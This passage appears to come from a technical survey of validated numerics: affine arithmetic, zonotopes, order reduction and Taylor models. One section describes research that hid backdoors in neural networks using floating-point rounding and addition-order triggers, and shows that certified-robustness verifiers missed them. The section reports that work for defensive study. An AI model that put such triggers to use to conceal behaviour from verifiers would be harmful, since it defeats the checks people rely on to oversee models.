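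- Rounding the coefficient down to 0.33 gives u the range [0.67, 1.33], which misses the true ends 2/3 and 4/3.
- Rounding it up to 0.34 gives u a sound range. But x − u then becomes 2 + 0.66ε₁, with the range [1.34, 2.66], although x − u can be as low as 1.333 and as high as 2.667.

The remedy is to write u = 1 + 0.33ε₁ + 0.01ε₂, where 0.01 is the rounding error, 1/300, rounded up. Then x − u lies in [1.32, 2.68], which is sound. Rounding the new coefficient up is safe because no other quantity contains ε₂ yet. If the coefficient is larger than necessary, the true value corresponds to an ε₂ closer to 0.

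Comba and Stolfi bound the rounding error of every coefficient in an operation, add up these bounds, and include the total in the error term that a nonlinear operation creates anyway. Because this term has its own symbol, rounding errors too can cancel later, as in the example, where (u + 1) − u gives exactly 1.

Rounding the slope of a linear approximation can make its bounds invalid if the offset and error are not adjusted to match. For a ReLU with z in [−1, 2], the slope is 2/3, and the offset and error are both 1/3. If the program rounds the slope to 0.67 and keeps the other two values, the upper bound at z = −1 is about −0.003, below the true output of 0. For square roots, Comba and Stolfi round the slope first and then find the offset and error that suit the rounded slope. Doing the same for the ReLU gives an offset and error of 0.335 each.

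### Interval coefficients and remainders

A program can also handle rounding without adding symbols. Messine suggests replacing each coefficient with a narrow interval whose endpoints are the nearest numbers the computer can store. This is Hansen's device from 1975, used only for rounding. In the example, u becomes 1 + [0.33, 0.34]ε₁ and x − u lies in [1.33, 2.67], which is slightly tighter than with a new symbol. But, as in Hansen's arithmetic, errors no longer cancel, so (u + 1) − u is now 1 + [−0.01, 0.01]ε₁.

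Taylor models, which consist of a polynomial in the inputs and a remainder interval, have used both interval and ordinary coefficients. According to Neumaier, Eckmann, Koch and Wittwer used narrow intervals as coefficients in 1984. COSY, the software of Berz and Makino, uses ordinary floating-point numbers and moves the rounding errors into the remainder. For linear polynomials f and g, Neumaier reconstructs COSY's addition rule roughly as follows. The program adds the coefficients with ordinary rounding, which gives h₀, h₁, …, hₙ, and sets the new remainder to

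R_f + R_g + (|h₀| + |h₁|r₁ + … + |hₙ|rₙ)[−η, η],

where rᵢ is the half-width of input i and η is the relative error of one rounding, about 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision (64-bit numbers). In the two-decimal example, u would be 1 + 0.33ε₁ with the remainder [−0.01, 0.01], and (u + 1) − u would have a remainder twice as wide.

Neumaier had seen no convincing evidence that COSY's choice was an essential improvement over interval coefficients. The choice hardly matters when the inputs vary a lot, because rounding affects only the last digits. For inputs uncertain only in their last digits, he thought the question needed a theoretical analysis or a thorough comparison.

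In long iterations, errors in the remainder can grow exponentially, because the wrapping effect enlarges them even if it does not affect the polynomial. With repeated rotations by 45 degrees, an error of 10⁻¹⁶ exceeds 1 after 107 steps. If each rounding error of that size has its own noise symbol, the errors rotate without growing, and their total after 107 steps is below 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. This adds two symbols per rotation, or 214 in all.

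### From a demand for proof to machine-checked libraries

Neumaier's more serious complaint was about documentation. In 2001, Berz and colleagues used Taylor models to compute rigorous bounds on the path of an asteroid. Neumaier argued that to call such a result fully rigorous, they had to cite a documented error analysis for IEEE arithmetic, the standard that specifies how computers round, or prove that their own error formulas were valid under it. He added that lectures in 2002 had supplied much of the missing information.

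In *Taylor Models and Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2005), Revol, Makino and Berz wrote out COSY's algorithms for multiplying a Taylor model by a number and for adding and multiplying two Taylor models. They proved that the results always contain the true function.

A proof on paper can still contain errors, and the program may differ from the algorithm in the proof. In *Taylor Models*, Traut and Immler (2025) implement Taylor models in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof by computer. As in COSY, a Taylor model consists of a polynomial with floating-point coefficients and an interval. A separate rounding operation splits a polynomial p into a polynomial l with shorter coefficients and a rest r. They prove in Isabelle that p = l + r everywhere, so the program can keep l and add the range of r to the interval.

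Traut and Immler have not yet proved that the coefficients of l are as short as requested, and a note in the code marks this as still to do. Longer coefficients would slow the program down but not make it unsound. The library handles functions built from arithmetic operations, exponentials, sines, square roots and the like. It imports parts of an earlier Isabelle library in which Immler formalised affine arithmetic.

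### Rounding in network verifiers

Singh and colleagues presented DeepZ as sound for floating-point arithmetic. In the later DeepPoly paper, Singh, Gehr and colleagues contrast DeepZ with earlier verifiers that they call unsound in this respect. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes how verifiers like DeepZ handle rounding. They use interval coefficients, as Messine suggested, with an extra margin that Miné developed for program analysis in 2004. In double precision, when the verifier adds two intervals, it rounds the ends outward and then widens the sum by 2⁻⁵² times the magnitude of each interval, plus the smallest positive number the computer can store. In single precision (32-bit numbers), the factor is 2⁻²³. The margin is meant to let the verifier compute in higher precision than the network and with any rounding mode.

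Two attacks from 2021 showed that rounding in verification is a practical problem. In one of them, *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard found inputs that fooled networks a verifier had certified as robust. Szász and colleagues note that this attack works only if the verifier and the network use different precisions.

Some verifiers pass part of the problem to a solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which are linear programs where some variables must be whole numbers. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues exploited numerical errors in such a solver to conceal a *backdoor* they had added to a network, a hidden part that changes the network's answers under a certain condition. Verifiers that rely only on sound bound propagation do not have this weakness.

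Szász and colleagues attack those verifiers too. A verifier bounds the network as a function of real numbers, but the network in use adds floating-point numbers, whose sum can depend on the order of addition. Let ω = 2⁵³. In double precision, the next number after ω is ω + 2, and ω + 1 rounds to ω. So (1 + 1) + ω gives ω + 2, while (ω + 1) + 1 gives ω. Interval arithmetic in the first order returns [ω + 2, ω + 2], which excludes the second result. Parallel hardware can use either order, and the order may change between runs.

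Affine arithmetic doesn't help here because the terms are constants, so there is no shared uncertainty to track. Szász and colleagues prove that DeepZ's extra margin is not enough either. If the verifier adds nine 1s and then ω, its lower bound stays above ω, but a network that starts with ω loses each 1 to rounding and returns ω. The affine form still contains the real sum, ω + 9, but not the network's output.

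To test this in practice, they started from a digit classifier that Wong and Kolter had trained to be robust. They inserted backdoors whose trigger is a sum like the ones above, so that the triggers depend on precision or the order of addition and not on the image. The classifier got 98.11% of the test images right when the backdoor was inactive and 0.11% when it was active. They ran the networks with triggers based on order in eight environments, combining two software libraries, ordinary processors or GPUs, and batches of one or ten images. Then they gave all the networks to eight verifiers in ten configurations, asking about 100 images each:

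| Trigger | Environments that activated it | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Computation in the other precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order 1: interval bounds in the usual order cover it | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order 2: 512 terms of 1/256, then ω, then −ω | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order 3: 512 terms of 1, then ω, then −ω | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

With one library on a GPU, the first of the order triggers was active for single images but not for batches of ten. DeepZ and DeepPoly were among the four configurations that detected the second, but Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, since wider intervals or a different order inside the verifier may have covered the result. The third trigger never fired in the tested environments, so failures to detect it show a gap in the guarantee more than a practical danger. The precision trigger is more worrying, because people can easily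 verify a network in 64-bit arithmetic and run it in 32-bit.

Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the smallest or largest result is computationally intractable in general. They expect practically sound verifiers to need strong assumptions about the environment. For sums, this seems too pessimistic, because a verifier needs only a bound that holds for every order. Whatever the order, adding k numbers with rounding to nearest gives an error of at most

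(k − 1)η(|x₁| + … + |x_k|), with η = 2⁻⁵³ in double precision.

For the third order trigger, this is about 1,026, so the verifier would get the range 512 ± 1,026, which contains 0, and would detect the backdoor. For 1,000 ordinary terms with a total magnitude of 100, the bound is about 0.006 in single and 10⁻¹¹ in double precision. The verifier would still need the precision as an input, and the formula does not cover libraries that compute convolutions with a different algorithm.

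### How fast the forms grow

According to Comba and Stolfi, m operations on inputs with n noise symbols take O(m(n + m)) time and memory in affine arithmetic. Each operation adds at most one symbol, so no form has more than n + m symbols, and an operation takes time and memory proportional to the length of its forms. They expected most forms to contain only a few symbols, even if a long-running program created billions, so their implementation stores only the nonzero coefficients, each with the index of its symbol.

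This does not help in a fully connected network, where every neuron depends on the whole previous layer. Consider a classifier with 784 input pixels and ten hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, where all 10,000 neurons are unstable. Its outputs depend on 10,784 noise symbols. The forms of the last hidden layer alone have about 10.8 million coefficients. Propagating the zonotope through the network takes about 52 billion multiplications, roughly 5,300 times as many as evaluating the network once.

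Stable neurons add no symbol in exact arithmetic. If the verifier also gave rounding errors their own symbols, every neuron would add one, stable or not. Using interval coefficients avoids these extra symbols.

In a program with a loop, the number of symbols has no limit. Goubault and Putot (2008), in *Perturbed affine arithmetic for invariant computation in numerical program analysis*, study a filter that computes each output from the last two outputs and the last three inputs:

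xᵢ = 0.7eᵢ − 1.3eᵢ₋₁ + 1.1eᵢ₋₂ + 1.4xᵢ₋₁ − 0.7xᵢ₋₂.

Each new input lies between 0 and 1 and adds a new symbol. After 99 passes, the affine form gives the exact range, about [−1.091, 2.757]. The newest symbol has a coefficient of 0.35, while the oldest has one below 10⁻⁸, so most of the terms contribute almost nothing.

### Order reduction

*Order reduction* replaces a zonotope with a slightly larger one that has fewer generators. The usual method selects the least important generators and encloses their sum in a box. The box's half-width in each coordinate is the sum of the absolute values of the selected generators' coefficients in that coordinate, so one generator per coordinate replaces all the selected ones.

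Control theory and the study of dynamical systems needed this long before network verification. Kühn (1998) enclosed the orbits of dynamical systems in zonotopes with a limited number of generators. Neumaier thought that, among the known ways of reducing the wrapping effect, Kühn's zonotopes held the best promise. Combastel (2003) used zonotopes to estimate the state of a system from measurements, keeping the longest generators and boxing the rest. Girard (2005), who computed the states that an uncertain linear system can reach, ranked generators by a different measure,

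(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|) − max |gᵢ|,

and boxed those with the lowest values. This measure is 0 for a generator parallel to an axis, since boxing it loses nothing.

The pair x̂ = 10 + 2ε₁ + ε₂ − ε₄ and ŷ = 20 − 3ε₁ + ε₃ + 4ε₄ from earlier shows the difference. Suppose the program may keep only three generators, so it must box three of the four and keep one:

| Generator | Length (Combastel) | Girard's measure |
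|---|---|---|
| (2, −3) | 3.61 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (−1, 4) | 4.12 | 1 |

Girard's rule keeps (2, −3). The other three add up to half-widths of 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 and 0 + 1 + 4 = 5, so the new generators are (2, −3), (2, 0) and (0, 5). Combastel's rule keeps (−1, 4) and adds (3, 0) and (0, 4). The separate ranges of x and y stay the same in both cases, but the joint set grows:

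| | Area | Range of x + y |
|---|---|---|
| All four generators | 64 | [24, 36] |
| Girard's rule | 104 | [22, 38] |
| Combastel's rule | 112 | [20, 40] |
| Box | 128 | [18, 42] |

Girard's rule does better here because (−1, 4) is long but nearly parallel to an axis, so boxing it loosens the enclosure less than boxing (2, −3).

### One private error term per quantity

Messine's solution to the growth is simpler. The form AF1 keeps the n input symbols and puts all later errors into one extra term:

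x̂ = x₀ + x₁ε₁ + … + xₙεₙ + xₙ₊₁εₙ₊₁, with xₙ₊₁ ≥ 0.

Addition and subtraction both add the error coefficients, so the arithmetic treats εₙ₊₁ as a separate unknown in each form, even though every form uses the same name for it. In the ten-layer network, this reduces the number of multiplications by a factor of about seven.

Merging the errors of nonlinear operations can widen later bounds, because the same error can reach a later operation by two paths. Messine overlooks this in reasoning that the errors are independent of each other and that merging them therefore loses no affine information. In the small network, AF1 gives y = 1 + ε₁ with an error of ±1, so its range is [−1, 3], the same as with the full affine form. It gives the difference d = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) as ε₂ with an error of ±1. The sum y + d = 2ReLU(z₁) then has an error of ±2 and the range [−3, 5]. Full affine forms cancel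 the error of ReLU(z₂) and give [−2, 4], while the true range is [0, 4].

Short affine forms are convenient for optimisation. *A Reliable Affine Relaxation Method for Global Optimization* (Ninin, Messine and Hansen, 2012) uses affine and interval arithmetic to turn a nonlinear problem into a linear program with no additional variables. Ninin, Messine and Hansen tested the method on 74 standard problems. (This is Pierre Hansen, not the author of the 1975 arithmetic.)

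Goubault and Putot wanted to analyse loops and branches, where a program can arrive at the same point with different affine forms. To cover all of them with one form, they add a term βε_U, where ε_U again stands for a separate unknown in each quantity. Their example is

x̂ = 1 + ε₁ + ε₂ + ε_U
ŷ = 2 − ε₁ + 2ε₂ + ε_U.

If ε_U were an ordinary shared symbol, it would cancel in x − y and give [−4, 2]. Their rule adds the two coefficients instead, so x − y lies in [−6, 4]. Unlike Messine, they still give each multiplication error its own symbol and use the private term only where merging requires it. They prove that their analysis with this arithmetic reaches finite bounds for every stable linear filter, however many times the loop runs.

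The third version comes from DiffAI, the training method mentioned earlier, which Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018), in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, introduced. Their *hybrid zonotope*, as Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2019), in *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*, write it out, gives each neuron v the form

c_v + b_vβ_v + e_v·e,

with a centre c_v, a private error b_vβ_v, and coefficients e_v for a vector e of shared symbols.

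These are the same kind of set, a zonotope plus a box. The 2019 paper credits it to Goubault and Putot, and *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) cites both groups for it. But Messine's AF1 follows the same rules for linear operations and appeared six years before Goubault and Putot's paper. A Taylor model with a linear polynomial and a symmetric remainder describes the same kind of set too. The methods differ in which errors they keep shared:

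| Method | Shared symbols | Private term |
|---|---|---|
| Messine's AF1 | Inputs | All later errors |
| Goubault and Putot | Inputs and multiplication errors | Differences between merged forms |
| Hybrid zonotope (Mirman and colleagues) | As many as the user chooses | The remaining errors |
| Linear Taylor model | Inputs | All later errors, including rounding |

Because the sets are the same, they share the weakness that private errors suffer from the wrapping effect. In the filter above, for example, the true errors shrink by about 16% per pass, but errors in a private term grow by 79%.

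In 2019, Mirman and colleagues added a way to move errors between the two parts during the computation. A *correlation layer* gives selected neurons' private errors their own shared symbols. This leaves the set unchanged but allows later layers to cancel these errors. A *decorrelation layer* does the reverse and is a form of order reduction. One version keeps the k generators with the largest sums of absolute values and moves the others into the private terms. In the example with four generators, (2, −3) and (−1, 4) tie under this rule because both sums are 5. *PaRoT* (2020), a framework for robust training, uses the same conversions and treats boxes and ordinary zonotopes as special cases of the hybrid form.

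Moving errors in this way makes it possible to train very large networks. One network in the 2019 paper has 311,000 neurons, far too many for each to have its own symbol. A ReLU's new error affects only one neuron at first, so storing it with that neuron alone loses nothing until the next linear layer mixes the neurons. A correlation layer just before that linear layer can still preserve the most important links between neurons.

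### The other hybrid zonotope

The name "hybrid zonotope" now also refers to a different set, which Bird and colleagues introduced for control systems. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) defines it using some symbols that range over [−1, 1] as usual, others that can only be −1 or 1, and linear equations that may link them all. Fixing the two-valued symbols leaves a *constrained zonotope*, the part of a zonotope that satisfies the equations. With m two-valued symbols, the set is a union of up to 2ᵐ such pieces and need not be convex.

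This set can describe a ReLU exactly, because a two-valued symbol can select either the flat or the sloping part. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) shows that it can do the same for entire feedforward networks. The small network needs two such symbols, so its set has at most four pieces, and the computed output range is exactly [0, 2]. The network with 10,000 unstable neurons could need 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ pieces. The program does not list them, but it needs a mixed-integer solver. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) reports that the method works only on small networks so far.

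Zhang and Xu therefore limit the number of two-valued symbols. They rank the unstable ReLUs by the area of the triangle that encloses each one, and replace some with convex relaxations to stay within the limit. The hybrid zonotope of Mirman and colleagues gives up precision to save computation, whereas Bird's is more precise but needs much more computation.

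## Taylor models: a polynomial plus a remainder

Every form so far has been linear in its unknowns, so a curved function always leaves an error behind. Taylor models can keep the curvature as well. For a function f on a box D around a point x₀, a *Taylor model* of order n is a pair (P, I) of a polynomial P of degree at most n and an interval I such that

f(x) − P(x − x₀) lies in I for every x in D.

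The interval I is the *remainder interval*. P is usually the Taylor polynomial of f at x₀, but the definition doesn't require this (Bünger, 2017, *Shrink wrapping for Taylor models revisited*). The polynomials for all quantities in a computation use the same input variables, so terms they share, up to degree n, can cancel. Others had computed with such pairs of P and I before Berz and Makino made them popular.

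### Where the remainder comes from

To add two Taylor models, a program adds the polynomials and adds the remainders. Multiplication is harder, because the product of two polynomials of degree n can have degree 2n. Berz and Makino, in *High-Order Dependency Free Range Bounding for Validated Global Optimization*, keep the terms up to degree n as the new polynomial and move the higher terms, P_e, to the remainder:

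I = B(P_e) + B(P₁)I₂ + B(P₂)I₁ + I₁I₂,

where B(P) is an interval that contains the range of P over D.

For x(10 − x) on [4, 6], let x = 5 + s with s in [−1, 1]. The product (5 + s)(5 − s) = 25 − s² has degree 2, so a second-order model is exact and its range is [24, 25]. A first-order model moves −s² to the remainder, which gives 25 + [−1, 0]. The range is the same, but the remainder no longer shows how the error depends on s. If the program then adds (x − 5)², the second-order model gives exactly 25, and the first-order model gives [24, 26].

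Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov (2005), in *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs*, multiply second-order models of eˣ and cos x for x between −ln 2 and ln 2, or about ±0.693:

eˣ: 1 + x + x²/2 + [−0.112, 0.112]
cos x: 1 − x²/2 + [0, 0.010]

The squares cancel, so the new polynomial is 1 + x. The remainder has four parts:

| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Terms of degree 3 and 4, −x³/2 − x⁴/4 | [−0.225, 0.167] |
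| Remainder of eˣ times the polynomial of cos x | [−0.112, 0.112] |
| Remainder of cos x times the polynomial of eˣ | [0, 0.020] |
| Product of the two remainders | [−0.002, 0.002] |

The total is [−0.339, 0.301]. (Neher and colleagues print [−0.295, 0.485] because of errors in the last two products.) The true difference between eˣ cos x and 1 + x lies in [−0.155, 0.078], so the computed remainder is almost three times as wide as necessary.

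Functions such as exp need a rule of their own. For a plain input x in [−1, 1], Taylor's theorem gives

eˣ = 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + x⁴e^ξ/24

for some ξ between 0 and x. The last term lies in [0, e/24], so the third-order model has the remainder [0, 0.1133]. If the argument already has a Taylor model, the program splits it into its constant part c and the rest g, and uses

exp(c + g) = eᶜ(1 + g + g²/2 + … + gⁿ/n! + gⁿ⁺¹e^(θg)/(n + 1)!), with θ between 0 and 1.

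Taylor model arithmetic computes the powers of g with the product rule. The remainder collects the terms above degree n, the argument's remainder, and the last term of the series, which contributes only an interval.

This last term must be valid for every value the argument can take. Neher and colleagues give an example where it is not, inserting their model of cos x into their model of eˣ. At x = 0, the result is [2.339, 2.662], which misses the true value, e^(cos 0) = e ≈ 2.718. The enclosure fails because the remainder of the eˣ model, ±0.112, holds only for arguments up to 0.693, and cos x lies between 0.77 and 1. With a remainder that is valid on [−1, 1], they get 5/2 − x² + [−0.503, 0.504]. If they first split off the constant 1 from the cosine model, they get e − (e/2)x² + [−0.007, 0.106], whose remainder is about a ninth as wide.

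For functions of one variable, the error bound can also shrink toward the centre of the input range. Streeter and Dillon (2023) derive the tightest bounds of this kind. For eˣ on [−1, 1], their quadratic bound is 1 + x + [0.367, 0.719]x², which is exact at x = 0.

### Accelerators and cancellation

Berz and Makino developed these methods for particle accelerators. Makino and Berz (2017), in *Verified Computations Using Taylor Models and Their Applications*, describe the scale of the problem for the Tevatron, a ring with a circumference of 6.28 km. Particles had to circulate in it for about ten hours at almost the speed of light, passing 10,000 magnets on every turn. This makes 1.7 billion turns and 17 trillion encounters with magnets. (The slides give about ten times as many, because they count ten hours as 400,000 seconds.)

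Following a whole beam through so many steps with sound bounds is hopeless. A more practical approach is to find a quantity that stays almost constant and bound how much one turn can change it. Proving that this quantity drifts by less than 1% in ten hours requires a bound below 6 × 10⁻¹² for one turn. The change is a small difference between large expressions, with 10⁴ to 10⁵ terms that almost cancel, but interval arithmetic adds up the widths of all these terms.

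A test function in Berz and Makino's slides shows the same difficulty in one variable. They take the power series of cos x up to x⁶⁰ and evaluate it around multiples of π/4. The further x is from 0, the larger the terms that have to cancel. For x within 0.5 of π/4, evaluating the series term by term with intervals gives a range only a third too wide. For x within 0.5 of 13π/4, the true range is 0.68 wide, but the interval result is about 14,000 wide.

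Taylor models around 13π/4 add up the coefficients before bounding anything, so only the remainder suffers. In exact arithmetic, its half-width is at most:

| Order | Half-width of the remainder |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 39 |
| 6 | 0.022 |
| 9 | 0.000004 |

Low orders are useless here, but at order 9 the remainder is negligible. In another example, sin²u + cos²u with u = eˣ⁺¹ always equals 1, but interval arithmetic gives [0.62, 1.38] for x in [−0.1, 0.1]. In a Taylor model of any order, every coefficient cancels except the constant term, which is 1, and the remainder shrinks as the order rises.

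### Errors that cannot cancel

Unlike an affine form, a first-order Taylor model puts all errors into one interval, where they cannot cancel. For (x² + 1) − (x² − 1) with x = 3 + s in [2, 4], affine arithmetic gives exactly 2 if the program computes x² once. The first-order Taylor model of x² is 9 + 6s + [0, 1]. Subtraction treats the two copies of [0, 1] as independent, so the result is [1, 3].

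A second-order model also gives 2, since s² is now part of the polynomial. But no finite order eliminates the remainder for eˣ. On [−1, 1], the third-order model gives (eˣ + 1) − (eˣ − 1) as 2 ± 0.1133, while affine arithmetic again gives exactly 2.

The Taylor model becomes the tighter of the two if the program computes x² twice. The affine result then widens to [0, 4], but the second-order Taylor model still gives 2 because both computations produce the same polynomial. An affine form can cancel errors from the same operation, while a Taylor model can cancel any terms up to degree n, no matter which operations produced them.

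The drawback of Taylor models is the number of coefficients they can require. A polynomial of degree n in v variables has up to (n + v)!/(n! v!) coefficients. For degree 3, this is at most 84 with six variables and 176,851 with a hundred.

### A good approximation with a poor range

*Verified Integration of ODEs and Flows Using Differential Algebraic Methods* (Berz and Makino, 1998) states that the error of an order-n Taylor model scales with the (n + 1)th power of the domain's width. The third-order model of eˣ follows this rule. Its remainder has a width of 0.113 on [−1, 1], 0.0043 on [−0.5, 0.5] and 0.0002 on [−0.25, 0.25], and on still narrower domains each halving divides it by about 16. *Efficient Control of the Dependency Problem Based on Taylor Model Methods* (Makino and Berz, 1999) likewise states that the overestimation decreases with a high power of the interval's width.

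Neumaier objected that this is true of the remainder but not of the computed range. To bound a function's range with a Taylor model, one must still bound the range of its polynomial. A method has *approximation order* k if, on every box of width at most ε in a given region, the range it computes is too wide by at most a constant times εᵏ. With simple interval evaluation of the polynomial, Taylor models of any order reach only k = 2, the same as centred forms.

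For example, x² − xy + y² with both inputs in [−r, r] is a polynomial, so its second-order model has no remainder. Its true range is [0, 3r²], but bounding it term by term gives [−r², 3r²], which is a third too wide however small r is. For the third-order model of eˣ on [−1, 1], adding the ranges of the terms and the remainder gives [−0.167, 2.780], which includes negative values. Adding the remainder to the polynomial's exact range instead gives [0.333, 2.780], much closer to the true range of [0.368, 2.718].

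Neumaier compared plain intervals, centred forms and Taylor forms on several functions. For x in [−r, r], with the values of r in the table, his formulas give these results:

| Function | r | True range | Intervals | Centred form | Taylor form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(1 + x) + 1/(1 − x) − 2/(1 − x²) | 0.1 | 0 | [−0.202, 0.222] | [−0.040, 0.040] | [−0.0002, 0.0002] at order 3 |
| 1/(1 − x) − 1/(2 − x) | 0.1 | [0.433, 0.585] | [0.383, 0.635] | [0.413, 0.587] | [0.424, 0.585] at high order |
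| (1 + x)⁴ | 0.5 | [0.063, 5.063] | [0.063, 5.063] | [−3.063, 5.063] | [−3.063, 5.063] |
| 1/(1 + x + 100x²) | 0.1 | [0.476, 1.003] | [0.476, 1.111] | [−0.222, 2.222] | Wider with each even order |

The first function is identically zero. Its Taylor coefficients cancel, so the error is of order r for intervals, r² for the centred form and r⁴ for a Taylor form of order 3. In the second function, x occurs twice but little cancels, and a Taylor form of any order improves only slightly on the centred form. Neumaier concluded that gains of this size do not justify the much greater computation.

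Interval arithmetic gives the exact range of (1 + x)⁴ because x occurs only once. The expanded form 1 + x(4 + x(6 + x(4 + x))) contains x four times, and evaluating it with intervals gives a range 62.5% too wide.

The last function is the most serious case. Its expansion begins

1 − x − 99x² + 199x³ + 9701x⁴ − 29601x⁵ − 940499x⁶,

and at x = 0.1 the terms in x², x⁴ and x⁶ all have magnitudes between 0.94 and 0.99. Even without the remainder, adding the ranges of the terms gives [−0.09, 1.10] at order 2, [−0.29, 2.27] at order 4 and [−1.53, 2.57] at order 6. The function has two complex poles at distance 0.1 from 0, so its Taylor series diverges at the ends of the interval. (For the centred form, Neumaier prints 1 ± 1.11, but his slope formula gives 1 ± 1.22.)

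*Polynomial Inclusion Functions* similarly reports that Taylor models perform excellently on small domains, but that larger domains require a higher order to keep the remainder from growing too large. Raising the order can also worsen the result, as Neumaier's last function shows. Narrowing the domain to [−0.01, 0.01] helps because the terms then shrink quickly.

### Better bounds for the polynomial

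Makino's 1998 dissertation already contained a remedy for part of this problem, the *linear dominated bounder*. To find a lower bound, it uses the fact that the linear part of a polynomial is smallest at one end of each input's range. Suppose an input has linear coefficient c, and everything else in the model, including the remainder, varies by at most d. Moving more than d/|c| from that end raises the linear part by more than d, which the rest cannot offset, so the minimum must lie within d/|c| of that end. The bounder discards the rest of the range, expands the polynomial around the new midpoint and repeats the step until the range stops shrinking.

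For (1 + x)⁴ on [−0.5, 0.5], c is 4 and d is about 2.56. The interval that can contain the minimum shrinks from a width of 1 to 0.64, 0.29 and then 0.06, closing in on x = −0.5, where the function has its minimum of 0.0625. So Neumaier's example is evidence against evaluating the polynomial naively, not against the Taylor model.

Neumaier also gave a counterexample for the bounder, the function −x₁² − … − xₙ² with every input in [0.1h, 1.1h]. At the midpoint, each linear coefficient has magnitude 1.2h. If the program bounds each square as a product of two unrelated factors, the quadratic part varies by nh²/2. The distance d/|c| is then nh/2.4, which exceeds the box width h for n > 2, so the program can't discard anything. If the program uses the fact that squares are never negative, d is halved and the stall first occurs at n = 5. Neumaier added that successes in one or two dimensions can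 therefore be very misleading.

The bounder also doesn't help at a minimum inside the box, where the linear part vanishes. Berz and Makino's later slides describe two quadratic bounders for this case. The first finds the exact minimum of the quadratic part by examining the box and its faces of every dimension. This gives approximation order 3, but with n inputs there are up to 3ⁿ pieces to examine, or 59,049 for ten inputs.

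The second, the *quadratic fast bounder*, subtracts a quadratic Q ≥ 0 from P, so the minimum of P is at least the minimum of P − Q. Near a local minimum, Q can contain the whole quadratic part of P, leaving only the linear and higher-order terms to bound. If Q is centred at the minimiser of the quadratic part, the lower bound of the remaining linear terms is 0. For x² − xy + y², Q is the whole function and the bound is exactly 0, whereas interval arithmetic gave −r².

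Berz and Makino tested this bounder on a convex quadratic function in v variables. They divided a region around its minimum into 5ᵛ boxes and counted the boxes that each method could not rule out:

| Variables | Boxes | Intervals | Centred form | Quadratic fast bounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 8 | 1 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 15,625 | 12,434 | 1 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 | 9,622,750 | 1 |

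One box must remain because it contains the minimum. The test is as favourable as possible, since the function consists only of the convex quadratic part that the method removes. Still, optimisers do much of their work near such minima, and the bounder resolves Neumaier's objection there. It does not solve the general problem. Neumaier cites a result by Kreinovich that implies that reaching order 3 for every polynomial is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

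### Why the remainder still wraps

Taylor models also enclose the solutions of differential equations whose starting values are uncertain. Neher and colleagues work through

u′ = v, v′ = u², with u(0) in [0.95, 1.05] and v(0) in [−1.05, −0.95].

They write the starting values as 1 + a and −1 + b, with a and b in [−0.05, 0.05]. Each time step has three parts:

1. The program inserts its current polynomials for u and v into the right-hand sides and integrates over time, repeating this until the terms up to order n no longer change.
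2. It looks for remainder intervals that the same integration maps into themselves. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the true solution lies within them.
3. It inserts the end time, and the result becomes the starting set of the next step.

After one step of length 0.1 at order 3, u is 0.904667 + 1.01a + 0.1b with a remainder of [−0.00005, 0.00008]. After the second step, the remainder is [−0.00011, 0.00017], about twice as wide.

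The polynomial can describe a bent or twisted set, which boxes and zonotopes cannot. But the remainder is still a box at every step, so applying a matrix A multiplies its widths by |A|, the matrix of absolute values, as in interval arithmetic. Neumaier illustrated this near an unstable fixed point with the matrix whose rows are (6.2, −3.8) and (6.3, −3.7). Its eigenvalues are 2 and 0.5, so true deviations roughly double at each step. The spectral radius of |A| is 10, so a remainder of 10⁻¹⁶ from rounding grows to about 1 in 16 steps. Berz had claimed that Taylor models lead to a "practical elimination of the wrapping effect", but Neumaier called this unfounded because of such growth.

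Berz and Makino use two more techniques to limit this growth. *Shrink wrapping* enlarges the polynomial until it covers the remainder, and then sets the remainder to zero. Bünger's simplest example is the model x + [−δ, δ] with x in [−1, 1], which becomes (1 + δ)x. The two models have the same range but can give different bounds in later operations. With δ = 0.1, squaring the original gives [−0.21, 1.21], and squaring the new one gives [0, 1.21].

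In several dimensions, the program must multiply the remainder by the inverse of the polynomial's linear part. This works badly when the set has become long and thin, because the program must then enlarge the set a lot to cover even a small box. *Preconditioning* avoids the problem by writing the set as a composition of two Taylor models. The outer one describes a well-shaped set, such as a rotated rectangle, and the inner one gives the points of that set as a function of the original inputs. The integration changes only the outer model. After each step, the program chooses a new well-shaped outer set and moves everything else to the inner model. In *Recent Advances in the Validated Integration of ODEs*, Makino and Berz discuss several choices for the outer set, including coordinates that follow the curved path of the solution.

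Neher and colleagues tested these techniques on three linear systems with three variables. All starting values were between 0.999 and 1.001. At time 100, the bounds on the first variable were:

| System | No extra technique | Shrink wrapping | Preconditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction at different rates | ±4 × 10²² | ±2 × 10¹¹¹ | [0.1456, 0.1473] |
| Rotation | ±8 × 10³⁶ | [1.4922, 1.4952] | [1.4922, 1.4952] |
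| Both | ±9 × 10⁴³ | ±2 × 10¹⁰⁷ | [1.3459, 1.3486] |

Shrink wrapping succeeds on the pure rotation, which keeps the set's shape, but fails when different rates of contraction flatten the set. Preconditioning succeeds on all three systems. So does AWA, an older solver by Rudolf Lohner that encloses the solutions in rotated boxes, and it needed about an eighth as many steps on the two systems with rotation. Curved sets have no advantage for linear systems. On the nonlinear example with u and v, AWA broke down at time 3.75, while COSY with preconditioning continued to time 6.

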